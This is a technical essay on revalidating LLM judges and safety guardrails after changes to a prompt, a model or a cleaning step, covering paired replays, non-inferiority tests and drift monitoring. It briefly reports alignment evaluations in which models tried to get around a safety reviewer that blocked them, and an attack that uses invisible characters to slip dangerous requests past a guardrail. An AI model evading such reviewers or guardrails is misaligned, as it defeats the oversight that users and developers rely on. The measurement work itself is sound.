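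Suspending a guardrail is more disruptive than suspending an internal agent, which a company can do without for a day. Without the guardrail, the company must either shut down the chatbot or run it unprotected. The strict rule is therefore practical for a guardrail only if the last validated configuration is still available.

*PromptOps* treats recalibration as a series of decisions about when it is worth the cost. After the researchers caused a judge to drift, repeatedly updating its prompt could restore its performance, but the best timing depended on the judge's model and the cost of the updates. This suggests that teams should not all follow the same schedule, although choosing when to recalibrate based on risk works only if the team understands that risk.

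The four responses combine the two approaches. Every change to the rendered input, model, settings, parser or threshold leads at least to a paired replay, and the team weighs risk only when deciding whether to pay for new labels. If someone says their edit is harmless, the team can use the replay to check by the end of the day instead of relying on that person's judgment.

### What AI developers publish

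AI companies publish less about how they recheck their graders than about how they retest the models those graders score. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, one of the more informative, reports in its change log that OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after publication because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

On the same day, OpenAI added results from "slightly updated" versions of five alignment evaluations. It ran the new versions on Astra and the other models in the comparison, so their results can be compared. One of the five tests whether a model tries to get around a safety reviewer that has blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs under the original version and 7.3% under the updated one, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 4.3% under the updated version. Comparing Luna's figure with Sol's original one would give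 a gap of 0.7 percentage points, but the gap is 3.0 points when both models take the updated version. It is unclear from the phrase "slightly updated" whether the tasks or the grader changed, and part of the difference could be chance.

The card also describes a monitor that searches records of coding work for misbehaviour. OpenAI expanded the monitor from 6 categories to 11, then used it to score GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the same 54,218 tasks. It flagged 73 of Sol's results as severe and 34 of Astra's. Using the same monitor for both models removes the effect of the new categories, but the comparison still assumes that the monitor's error rates are similar for both. A false positive rate of 0.05% would produce about 27 false flags, most of Astra's 34.

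OpenAI comes closer to revalidating its misuse monitor, which looks for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Experts checked the test examples, which include difficult cases from real traffic, and the company reports how the whole system performed at Astra's launch. OpenAI says the system's reasoning model performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5.

In the summary of its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that it updated the suite behind its multi-turn safety tests and that the model's overall performance is comparable to Sonnet 4.6's. The summary alone doesn't show whether both models took the updated tests. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a test of political even-handedness in which "another Claude model" grades the answers to 1,350 pairs of requests. That description doesn't identify which version of Claude is the grader, but the evaluation is open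 source and its code may identify it.

Tools for building evaluators don't prompt developers to keep better records. OpenAI's *Graders*, the reference page for its evaluation tools, lists six fields for a grader that assigns labels: the input, the possible labels, the labels that count as a pass, the model, the grader's name and its type. None of these fields is for error rates or the date of the last validation, so developers have to store them elsewhere.

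Safety frameworks, which set out how companies will manage severe risks, tie retesting mainly to the capabilities of the model under test. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* quotes a rule from the company's framework at the time, under which a model that wasn't "notably more capable" needed no further testing. Anthropic still ran some tests voluntarily, along with a shortened set of safeguard evaluations. A rule like this doesn't cover a new grader that scores an unchanged model. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes an Anthropic policy to regularly update its classifiers with data from monitoring, incidents and its bug bounty programme. These updates help against new attacks, but somebody should measure the error rates again after each one.

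The companies may well do more than they publish, and publishing some details would help attackers. But they could publish a change log without revealing how to evade a safeguard. It could include which part of an evaluation changed, how many verdicts flipped on the same outputs, and whether people checked the flipped verdicts.

### Who decides, and urgent fixes

The person who made a change can run the comparison and propose a response, but someone who relies on the verdicts should make the decision. OpenAI separated these roles for GPT-6 Sol and Luna by having an advisory group recommend whether the safeguards were sufficient and company leadership decide. A routine prompt edit doesn't need a committee, and software can set the minimum response based on the differences it finds, such as requiring a paired replay whenever a rendered input changes. Anyone on the team could then choose a stronger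 response, but a weaker one would need a second person's approval and a written reason.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends deciding in advance how much agreement with human labels is enough, and advises against using an LLM judge as the final authority in high-stakes decisions.

Some changes are too urgent to wait for new labels. Suppose attackers discover that invisible characters let dangerous requests past a guardrail, and a one-line cleaning step would block these requests. Waiting a week would leave users exposed to a known attack just to rule out a possible fault in the fix. The team should release the fix and run a paired replay the same day. The replay should include plenty of ordinary texts in languages that use accents or non-Latin scripts, where a cleaning step that removes too much is most likely to do damage.

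Until the revalidation is complete, the team can run both the old and new configurations and block an answer if either one flags it. The guardrail then still blocks whatever the old configuration would have caught. Running both takes more computing and can raise more false alarms. If each configuration has an FPR of 0.05, the combined rate can reach 0.10. If the emergency is too many false alarms, this doesn't help, and returning to the last validated configuration is usually safer.

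An evaluator that only measures harm seldom needs an urgent change, because a delayed report hurts nobody. If the company changes one quickly, it should label the new verdicts with the evaluator's configuration and leave them out of the trend until it has measured its new error rates.

An urgent fix also needs a named owner and a deadline for revalidation. Otherwise the temporary configuration becomes permanent, and the next change starts from a version nobody has validated. The team can make the fix expire automatically at the deadline unless the owner has recorded the new error rates or a second person has approved an extension.

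## Testing the new configuration against the validated one

When a change needs more than a note in the validation record, the team first runs the same raw items through both configurations and counts how many verdicts change. Judge calls cost little compared with human labels, so the team does this before deciding how many items people have to label.

### Choosing the items

Most of the items should be a random sample of current traffic, stored as raw text so that they pass through every pipeline step. A random sample contains few rare cases, so the team also adds texts that the changed step will alter, borderline answers, and examples of harms that occur only once or twice a month.

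The team has to record which items it added so that it can adjust the results to match traffic. Suppose long answers make up 5% of the harmful answers in traffic but half of those in the sample, and the new configuration loses 10 points of TPR on long answers only. TPR then falls by 5 points in the sample but by only 0.5 points in traffic. *Clinical and analytical validation of MI Cancer Seek®* compared a new cancer test with an older one on an enriched set of samples, and then made the same kind of adjustment to the agreement figures.

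The old configuration's flags are the easiest source of harmful items, but a test that uses only those items is biased against the new configuration. On 200 harmful answers that the old configuration flagged, its TPR is 100% by construction, so the new one can only match it or do worse. If the judge is noisy, even the old configuration would seem to have got worse when rerun. The team therefore also needs harmful items from user reports, red-teaming and a random sample of unflagged answers.

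### Running both configurations and counting flips

Each item goes through each configuration twice, as in the rewording tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues. The team should mix runs from both configurations on the same day, because otherwise an unannounced change at the provider could look like an effect of the edit.

Suppose that on 1,000 items the old configuration disagrees with itself 20 times, the new one disagrees with itself 30 times, and the two disagree with each other 60 times. Noise explains about 25 of the 60 disagreements (the average of 20 and 30), and the change explains about 35. As with ΔJSS, this subtraction can hide part of the effect when a judge is noisy. The cancer study similarly ran the older test twice and compared the two runs' agreement with each other to the new test's agreement with the older one.

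The live evaluator judges each item once, so the team should calculate error rates from the first run and use the second only to measure noise. A team that uses whichever run looks better is testing a configuration that nobody uses. If the provider has retired the old judge, the team can compare the new verdicts only with those stored at validation.

Somebody should read a few dozen flips before labelling starts. A broken parser or an empty input is usually obvious from these, and the team can fix it and repeat the replay.

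### Labelling the flips and a sample of the rest

Labels for the flips alone show whether accuracy rose or fell, because items with the same verdict from both configurations can't change it:

**change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / all items**

Labeling only the flips isn't enough to calculate the error rates. Suppose that in a replay of 2,000 items, people find 14 lost detections and 4 new ones among the flips. The net loss of 10 detections lowers the TPR by 5 points if the sample contains 200 harmful items, but by 10 points if it contains 100. To estimate the number of harmful items, people also have to label items that didn't flip, including some that both configurations passed as harmless.

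She and colleagues labelled 30 flips for each output guardrail. These labels therefore gave no error rates, and 30 flips are also too few to judge a single guardrail. Overall, they found that 64% of flips were negative, which is close to a split of 19 negative and 11 positive for one guardrail. If that guardrail's accuracy had not changed, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in five.

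A team that needs error rates should therefore add a random sample of unflipped items to the labelling queue. It should mix these with the flipped items and hide the evaluator's verdicts, since labellers may hesitate more over an item if they know the two configurations disagreed on it.

### Raw or cleaned text

The label should describe the text whose harm the company cares about, usually the raw text because users receive it. Labeling the cleaned text instead makes little difference unless cleaning removes evidence of harm, in which case the labels won't reveal the errors this causes.

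Suppose an evaluator had a TPR of 0.90 when it was validated, and a new cleaning step then deletes the only sign of harm in 20 of 100 harmful answers. The evaluator misses those 20 and 10 of the other 80, so its TPR falls to 0.70. Labellers who read the cleaned text mark only the 80 as harmful. Against their labels, the evaluator catches 70 of 80, for a TPR of 0.875, and the team concludes that the TPR fell by 2.5 points when it fell by 20. If the 100 harmful answers are the only harmful ones among 1,000, correcting with the error rates measured on cleaned text gives a harm rate of 8%. That is the share of answers that are still harmful after cleaning, but users receive the uncleaned answers, 10% of which are harmful.

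A second set of labels, for the cleaned text, is also useful. In this example, it shows that the cleaning step caused 20 of the 30 misses, which a better judge could not fix, and that the judge caused the other 10. There is an exception to the rule when the company removes dangerous links before an answer reaches the user. Labellers should then label the version without links, because that is what the user receives.

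Labellers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured against imperfect labels describe agreement with the labeller, which can differ from agreement with the truth. The difference is large when harm is uncommon. Suppose labellers read 1,000 answers, find 95 of the 100 harmful ones, and wrongly mark 45 of the 900 harmless ones as harmful. They have then marked 140 answers as harmful, and almost a third of those are harmless. Against these labels, an evaluator with a true TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.05 would score a TPR of only 0.63, and a real 5-point drop in TPR would appear as a 3.4-point drop.

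The paper shows how to correct for known human error rates, but the correction assumes that people and the evaluator make mistakes independently. This assumption is doubtful for borderline answers, which are hard for both to judge. Having a second person check every item marked harmful is a simpler safeguard.

### Reading the result on 200 harmful items

Suppose the team now has 200 harmful items with checked labels. The old configuration caught 14 that the new one misses, and the new one catches 4 that the old one missed. The TPR has fallen by 10/200, or 5 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for this loss is

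**(lost − gained)/n ± (1.96/n) · √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/n)**

Here the interval runs from about 0.9 to 9.1 points. Its width depends mainly on the number of flips, so judge noise widens the interval even when the noise favours neither configuration.

The McNemar test checks whether the flips are split between losses and gains more unevenly than chance would explain. If the two configurations had the same TPR, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Eighteen coin tosses split 14 to 4 or more unevenly about 3% of the time, so the exact test gives p ≈ 0.03. The calculation uses only the items that flipped.

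Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version because it is so cautious that it misses real differences. In 9,595 scenarios without a real difference, its false alarm rate averaged 2%, below the 5% limit. They recommend the mid-p version, which gives less weight to the exact split observed and kept the false alarm rate at or below 5% in all of those scenarios. For 14 losses and 4 gains, it gives p ≈ 0.02.

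### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If the new configuration instead loses 12 detections and gains 12, the TPR is unchanged and the McNemar test is not significant, although 12% of the verdicts on harmful items have flipped. The 95% interval for the change in TPR runs from a 4.8-point loss to a 4.8-point gain, so the result is compatible with a 3-point loss, which the company might consider serious.

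A test may find no significant difference only because it was too small. If a team treats that result as a pass, it has an incentive to label as few items as possible. Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants to show that a new medicine is about as good as an existing one. They use a non-inferiority margin, δ, which is the largest loss they would accept. The new medicine passes only if the confidence interval rules out a loss of δ or more.

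The table applies a margin of 3 points to five possible results. "Largest plausible loss" is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval.

| Harmful items | Lost | Gained | Measured loss | McNemar p | Largest plausible loss | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 10.0 points | 0.22 | 19.7 points | No |
| 200 | 14 | 4 | 5.0 points | 0.03 | 8.4 points | No |
| 200 | 12 | 12 | 0.0 points | 1.00 | 4.0 points | No |
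| 825 | 50 | 49 | 0.1 points | 1.00 | 2.1 points | Yes |
| 2,000 | 60 | 30 | 1.5 points | 0.002 | 2.3 points | Yes |

In the first row, a measured loss of 10 points is not significant because the sample is small. In the last row, the new configuration is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a similar example, which shows that a pass doesn't mean two treatments are equally good.

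A new configuration is more likely to pass a test if the labels are unreliable or the harmful items are so blatant that any configuration would flag them. Non-inferiority trials have the same weakness, because careless measurement can hide that a new treatment is worse than the old one. The FDA warns that this can lead to a false conclusion. In an ordinary trial, careless measurement usually works against the company that ran it, since it tends to hide the treatment's benefit. The team can check its test by running a deliberately damaged configuration, such as one that deletes every second sentence. If the damaged configuration also passes, the test items are too easy.

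### How many harmful items the test needs

If the two configurations are really equally good, the number of harmful items needed is roughly

**n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · d / δ²**

where d is the flip rate among harmful items and δ is the margin. The value z_α is 1.645 if the team accepts a 5% chance of passing a configuration whose loss equals the margin, and z_β is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. With d = 0.12 and δ = 0.03, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.0009, or about 825 harmful items. Drug regulators usually allow only a 2.5% chance of a false pass, which would raise the number to about 1,050.

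At a harm rate of 10%, a random sample needs more than 8,000 answers to contain 825 harmful ones. The test needs far fewer harmful answers when the flip rate is lower, and at a flip rate of 4% it needs 275. Without pairing, it would need two separate samples with about 1,240 harmful answers each if both TPRs are 0.90.

The team doesn't know d in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it. When both TPRs are 0.90, d can range from 0 to 18%. The replay gives a flip rate for all items, but harmful ones may flip more often, so a team can label the first 100 harmful items, count the flips among them without checking which way they went, and recalculate n.

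The formula is an approximation. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* planned a paired comparison with a 5-point margin, a 10% flip rate, a 2.5% chance of a false pass and 80% power. It used a published method to calculate a sample size of 350 patients, while the formula above gives 314. The formula also assumes that the new configuration performs as well as the validated one. If the new configuration is actually one point worse, a test with a 3-point margin needs more than twice as many items to pass it reliably.

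The usual interval fails when no items flip, because it shrinks to zero width and seems to prove that nothing changed. If the true flip rate were 1.5%, a sample of 200 items would still contain no flips about 5% of the time, so a clean replay of 200 items is consistent with a true flip rate of up to about 1.5%. *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) derives an interval that also works when there are no flips. For 200 harmful items without a flip, this interval includes changes in TPR of up to 1.9 points in either direction. By the same method, 88 harmful items without a flip are enough to rule out a 3-point loss in TPR at the 5% level.

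### Setting the margin from the decision

The team should choose the margin, δ, based on the effect of losing a point of TPR. For a guardrail, that effect is the number of additional harmful answers that reach users. If a chatbot produces 2,000 harmful answers a month, each lost point lets through another 20. A company that could accept 60 more a month would set δ at 3 points. If it validated the guardrail at a TPR of 0.90 and set the lowest acceptable TPR at 0.88, δ can be at most 2 points, and the number of harmful items needed for the test rises from 825 to about 1,855.

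That limit also depends on how precisely the company knows the old configuration's TPR. A TPR of 0.90 measured on 100 harmful items has a 95% interval from about 0.83 to 0.94, so the true TPR may already have been below 0.88. A paired test measures only the loss between two configurations and can't rule this out, so the team also has to check the new TPR itself against the limit.

Drug regulators also set margins by requiring a new drug to keep a share of the standard drug's benefit, but this rule doesn't transfer well to guardrails. When the FDA assessed a new drug for heart attacks, earlier trials had shown that the standard drug lowered the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. The agency wanted the new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so the trial had to rule out a 1.05-point increase in the death rate. The same rule would let a guardrail's TPR fall from 0.90 to 0.45,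 which hardly any company would accept. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) makes the point about medicines that a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

An evaluator that estimates a harm rate needs a different calculation. With a true harm rate of 10%, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, each one-point drop in TPR lowers the corrected estimate by 0.01 × 0.10 / 0.85, or about 0.12 percentage points. Each one-point rise in FPR raises it by 0.01 × 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06 points. If the company wants to keep shifts in the estimate from pipeline changes within 0.35 points, it can allow a change of about 3 points in TPR but only a third of a point in FPR.

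If 1% of verdicts on harmless items flip, the team needs about 5,600 harmless items to rule out such a small rise in the FPR. When about 90% of traffic is harmless, people only need to label the items whose verdicts flipped, because the team already knows roughly how many harmless items its sample contains. Those labels show how many correct verdicts became false alarms and how many false alarms disappeared.

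An unnoticed improvement also distorts the corrected estimate, so the team should either measure and use the new error rates or show that the TPR has changed by less than δ in either direction. The European Medicines Agency calls the second option an equivalence comparison. With the figures above, this comparison needs about 1,140 harmful items instead of 825.

The team has to set the margin before seeing any results. If it can't test enough items to rule out a serious loss, it may be tempted to pick a margin it can meet. The agency says this is not good practice and that researchers should instead admit they can't show what they wanted to show.

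### Both error rates, and the groups behind them

A configuration can keep its TPR by flagging more cases overall, so it has to pass on the FPR as well. In *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* (2015), Shan, Amei and Young compared ways to test both at once. With 20 positive and 20 negative cases and margins of 5 points, the standard large-sample method wrongly passed 12.9% of inferior tests, although the target was 5%. With 50 of each, it still passed 8.2%. They recommend methods that calculate the probabilities exactly, and a small team can run these on an ordinary computer.

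Their way of dividing the 5% between the two rates is riskier. They choose two error limits that multiply to 5%, or about 22% each. A configuration would then pass about 5% of the time if both rates were as bad as the margins allow, but about 22% of the time if the TPR had fallen by the full margin and the FPR hadn't changed. A developer should therefore apply the 5% limit to each rate separately.

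An overall pass can also hide a serious loss in one group. Suppose 20 of the 200 harmful items are in Spanish, and the new configuration misses four of these that the old one caught. Recall falls by 20 percentage points on the Spanish items but only 2 points overall, and catching four more English items would cancel the overall drop. A McNemar test on the Spanish items alone gives p = 0.125, which isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level.

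Few teams can collect 825 harmful items for every language, topic and text length. Requiring every group to pass would also reject many good configurations, because if each of five groups has an 80% chance of passing, all five pass only about a third of the time. It makes more sense to collect enough items for the one or two groups that the change is most likely to affect, such as texts with accents when the change adds a normalization step. For the remaining groups, the team can read the flips and, if one group has an unusual number of losses, test that group separately on new items.

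### Moving the threshold

If the evaluator returns a score, lowering the threshold may recover lost detections. It also flags more harmless items, so the team needs to test the FPR again. As with converting scores after an upgrade, a new threshold can't correct a changed ranking or restore evidence that cleaning has removed.

A team should choose the threshold on one set of labelled items and run the non-inferiority test on another. If it picks the threshold at which the evaluator catches exactly 90 of 100 harmful items, the measured TPR on those items is 0.90 whatever the true rate is. On new items, the TPR could easily be anywhere between 0.84 and 0.96.

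### Wear on a reused label set

Rewording a prompt and retesting it on the same items also inflates the best score. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a judge's prompt, all with a true TPR of 0.85, and tests each on the same 200 harmful items. If the results varied independently, the highest score would be about 0.90 by luck alone. In practice they vary less, because all the versions are tested on the same items, but the highest score will still be too high.

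Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a configuration that should fail will pass. A configuration whose loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing one test. If the team makes small edits and tests ten such configurations on independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

A team can keep its test labels reliable for longer by maintaining two labeled sets. It can use the first as often as it likes to develop prompts and thresholds. It should use the second only for final tests, record each use, and keep prompt writers from reading its items. The team has to remove from both sets any item it uses as an example in the judge's prompt. The final set also needs new items from time to time, even if nobody overuses it, because traffic changes.

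### After a failed test

A failed test can mean that the new configuration is worse or that the sample was too small to tell. 14 losses and 4 gains are good evidence that it is worse. If there are 12 of each, the team has no such evidence, and it is sensible to label more items. The team should decide the total number of items beforehand, because a team that checks the result after every batch and stops at the first pass will approve too many bad configurations.

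If the new configuration is worse, the simplest response is to revert. The team can also revert only part of the change, for example by sending texts with links through the old cleaning step. Reverting isn't possible if the provider has retired the old judge, and it may be unwise if the change closed a security hole.

For an evaluator that only estimates a harm rate, recalibrating may be enough. The team measures the new error rates and puts them into the correction formula, which works as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

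Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes its basic form. People label a random sample of current traffic, and the team subtracts the evaluator's average error on that sample from the flagged share:

**estimate = flagged share in traffic − (flagged share in labelled sample − harmful share in labelled sample)**

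The table gives the approximate half-width of each method's 95% interval, calculated from the published variance formulas. The calculations use a true harm rate of 10%, an FPR of 0.05, 200 labels and a very large amount of unlabelled traffic.

| Method | TPR 0.90 | TPR 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Correction formula, 100 harmful and 100 harmless items | ±4.6 points | ±6.1 points |
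| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | ±3.2 points | ±3.8 points |

With these figures, the correction formula is less precise than dropping the evaluator and counting the harmful answers among 200 random ones. Lee and colleagues found the same when they tested seven corrected judges on users' votes from Chatbot Arena. None beat human labels alone, although one did on an easier benchmark. They also show that splitting labels equally between harmful and harmless items is often inefficient. Under their rule, about 36 of the 200 labels in the spring configuration would go to harmful items and 164 to harmless ones, because errors in the FPR matter more when harm is uncommon. That split narrows the interval from ±4.6 to about ±3.7 points.

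Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample with the same harm rate as the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the rates differ, so the team can't reuse labels from a month with more or less harm. It can also give inaccurate estimates when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version of the method correctly found Gemma more accurate than Qwen, but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points when it was 4.8.

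Retraining takes longer. For a classifier, it means adding labelled examples of what the new configuration misses, and for an LLM judge it may mean a new prompt or further training. The result is another new configuration, which the team has to test on items it did not use in the repair.

The team can also restrict the evaluator to the cases where it still works. If the new configuration passes on short texts and fails on long ones, people can review the long ones, or the monthly report can cover only short texts and state that limit next to the figure. For a guardrail, the company has to decide what happens to the excluded texts, because leaving them unchecked would do more harm than using a guardrail that catches most of the harmful ones.

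## Monitoring an evaluator between validations

A team runs a paired replay or a revalidation when it learns of a change. Some changes are unannounced, so the team also has to look for them in the texts its evaluator receives and the verdicts it returns.

### Changes that nobody announces

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often providers seem to change a model or the software around it without notice. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible next tokens. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual range.

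They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely between providers, with nine suspected changes on 14 Fireworks endpoints and none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. It is therefore unclear what changed, and a jump in these probabilities might not change any verdicts.

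Some changes surprise the provider too. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, which at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, introduced a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Direct calls to the models were unaffected, so the changes could have affected a judge that ran through the coding tool but not the same judge called directly.

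A company can also overlook a change of its own. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, describes a classifier for biological risks that failed to run on the contractor conversations mentioned earlier. A switch intended for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the classifier's logs. The failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected 133 million conversations. An evaluator that has stopped running produces no flags, which can look like an absence of harm.

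### Why the score alone is ambiguous

If the average quality score of a chatbot's answers falls from 4.2 to 3.9, the average alone doesn't show why. The chatbot may have become worse, the judge may have become stricter, users may have started asking harder questions, or the answers may have taken on a style that the judge marks down unfairly.

An evaluator can also become less accurate while its score stays steady. With the spring error rates from the opening case, the company's evaluator flags 13.5% of answers when 10% are harmful. If the harm rate rises to 13.1% while the TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the evaluator still flags 13.5%, but the number of harmful answers it misses rises from 10 to 39 per 1,000 answers.

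*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proves that a change in the flagged share indicates a change in the harm rate if harmful and harmless answers each look as they did before and only their proportions differ. A new cleaning step or a new chatbot model breaks this condition.

### Checking the inputs

The cheapest checks count simple properties of the texts and replies, and need no labels.

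| Daily figure | Possible cause in the traffic | Possible cause in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | Longer conversations, a wordier chatbot | A cleaning step that deletes more |
| Share of texts cut at the length limit | Longer conversations | A lower limit, a longer prompt |
| Redaction marks per text | Users share more personal data | A new redaction tool |
| Unreadable or refused replies | More sensitive subjects | A new judge version or output format |
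| Verdicts recorded per text received | None | An evaluator that has stopped running |

Measuring the length of both the raw and the rendered text helps separate the two columns of causes. If the rendered texts get shorter and the raw ones don't, the cause is in the pipeline. In the opening case, the number of link placeholders would have jumped from zero on the day the engineer added the cleaning step, months before anyone wondered about the harm rate.

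Alarm limits should depend on the size of a change, because with enough traffic almost any difference is statistically significant. If a company judges 10,000 answers a week and the share cut off at the length limit rises from 4.0% to 4.8%, the rise is probably not due to chance, but it amounts to only 80 more answers a week. The company may reasonably ignore it.

These counts miss changes in subject or style that leave lengths and placeholders alone. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe a broader check, which trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. For an evaluator of chatbot answers, it could work as follows:

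1. Take 2,000 answers from the period of the last validation and 2,000 from this month, and remove dates and version numbers that would give the period away.
2. Split each group in half at random.
3. Train a classifier on the first halves to predict whether an answer is old or new.
4. Run it on the second halves and count how often it is right.
5. Compare the result with 50%, the accuracy of guessing. On 2,000 answers, chance alone rarely produces more than about 52%.
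6. If the accuracy is clearly higher, read the answers that the classifier most confidently calls new.

Rabanser and colleagues tested several methods on two collections of small images, which they altered in various ways. Comparing the outputs of a classifier already in use detected shifts best, while the old-versus-new classifier was more helpful for identifying what had changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes such a classifier as impractical for continuous monitoring because developers must retrain it for every new batch. For text, a simple classifier based on word counts trains quickly, so a monthly run is realistic.

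A detected shift doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator is making more errors. During a football tournament, an old-versus-new classifier would easily recognize new answers by the players' names, but the evaluator might judge those answers as well as any others. To check for errors, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that people label the items the classifier most confidently calls new and compare those labels with the evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluator judges these items well, the shift is probably harmless. If it judges them badly, the team knows there is a problem but can't tell how large it is, because the most unusual items don't represent traffic as a whole.

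None of these checks detects a change in how the judge responds to the same texts. If a provider replaces the model and the new one still returns readable verdicts, all the input statistics stay the same.

### Re-scoring a fixed set of items

A team can detect a changed judge by having it score the same texts again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. One judge failed on all 12 because its provider had withdrawn access. A team can notice a complete failure with 12 essays, but could easily miss a slight change in strictness.

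Li combines a larger anchor set with a rule for identifying the cause of a change. In the main experiment, a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a sample of about 30%. After every fifth answer, the stronger judge also re-scores one of 200 anchors, which people labelled before monitoring began. One test raises a product alarm if the scores of new answers fall. A second test raises a judge alarm if the gap between the stronger judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors changes in either direction.

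If only the product alarm sounds, the rule attributes the problem to the product. If the judge alarm sounds first, or within a set waiting period after the product alarm, the rule attributes the problem to the judge. The judge takes priority because a changed judge's scores on new answers no longer show whether the product got worse.

### The betting test

The team monitors the anchor scores continuously, and every ordinary significance test adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, even monthly testing would produce at least one false alarm in almost half of all years.

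Li's tests avoid this by treating the evidence as winnings in a fair game. Suppose the judge missed 10% of the harmful anchors at validation. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that misses have become more common. Each time the judge re-scores a randomly chosen harmful anchor, a miss doubles the wealth and a catch reduces it by a ninth. If the miss rate is still 10%, the game is fair:

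**0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1**

The gambler then breaks even on average. After 20 anchors, the gambler's wealth is 2² × (8/9)¹⁸, or about 0.5, if there were two misses, and 2⁷ × (8/9)¹³, or about 28, if there were seven.

The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who always stopped at 20 would profit on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often and however long the team checks. Li runs ten such bets at once, one in each direction for five measures of quality, and accepts a total false-alarm rate of 10%. That allows 1% for each bet, so the judge alarm sounds at 100. The size of each bet also adapts to earlier results.

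If the miss rate in the example rises to 30%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 25 to 30 harmful anchors on average. Small changes take much longer. For a rise from 10% to 13%, the average is about 650 harmful anchors even with the best possible bet.

### How well the method worked

Li tested it on simulated streams of 1,200 items drawn from two collections, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. In most streams the judge changed after item 300. The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the prompt change was the harsher scoring prompt described earlier.

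| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Silent version change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Prompt change blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms without any change, betting test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms without any change, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling z-test is an ordinary significance test that Li repeated after each new anchor score and describes as standard industry practice. Testing this often can cause many false alarms, but a team that tests once a month will see far fewer.

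The 60 out of 60 slightly overstates the detection rate. When comparing the tests, Li gives 97% for the same change, probably because two of the 60 alarms sounded before the judge had changed. The median delay was 498 answers, or about 100 anchor scores. The rule never attributed the version change to the product, but it could hardly have done so, because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

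The harsher prompt is a better test of the rule because it lowers the scores of new answers too. The 110 correct verdicts depended on a waiting period of 300 answers. With a period of 50, the rule wrongly returned "product" in 29 of the 120 runs instead of 10. In half of the runs the product had also become worse, and Li still counted "judge" as the right verdict, so a team that receives this verdict can't assume its product is fine.

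With too few anchors, the method can miss a change in the judge or, worse, attribute it to the product. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 answers, the method detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li artificially made the judge much harsher, the product alarm usually sounded long before the judge alarm, and the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The full method costs about 64% as much as running the stronger judge on every answer, with anchors accounting for less than a third of that cost.

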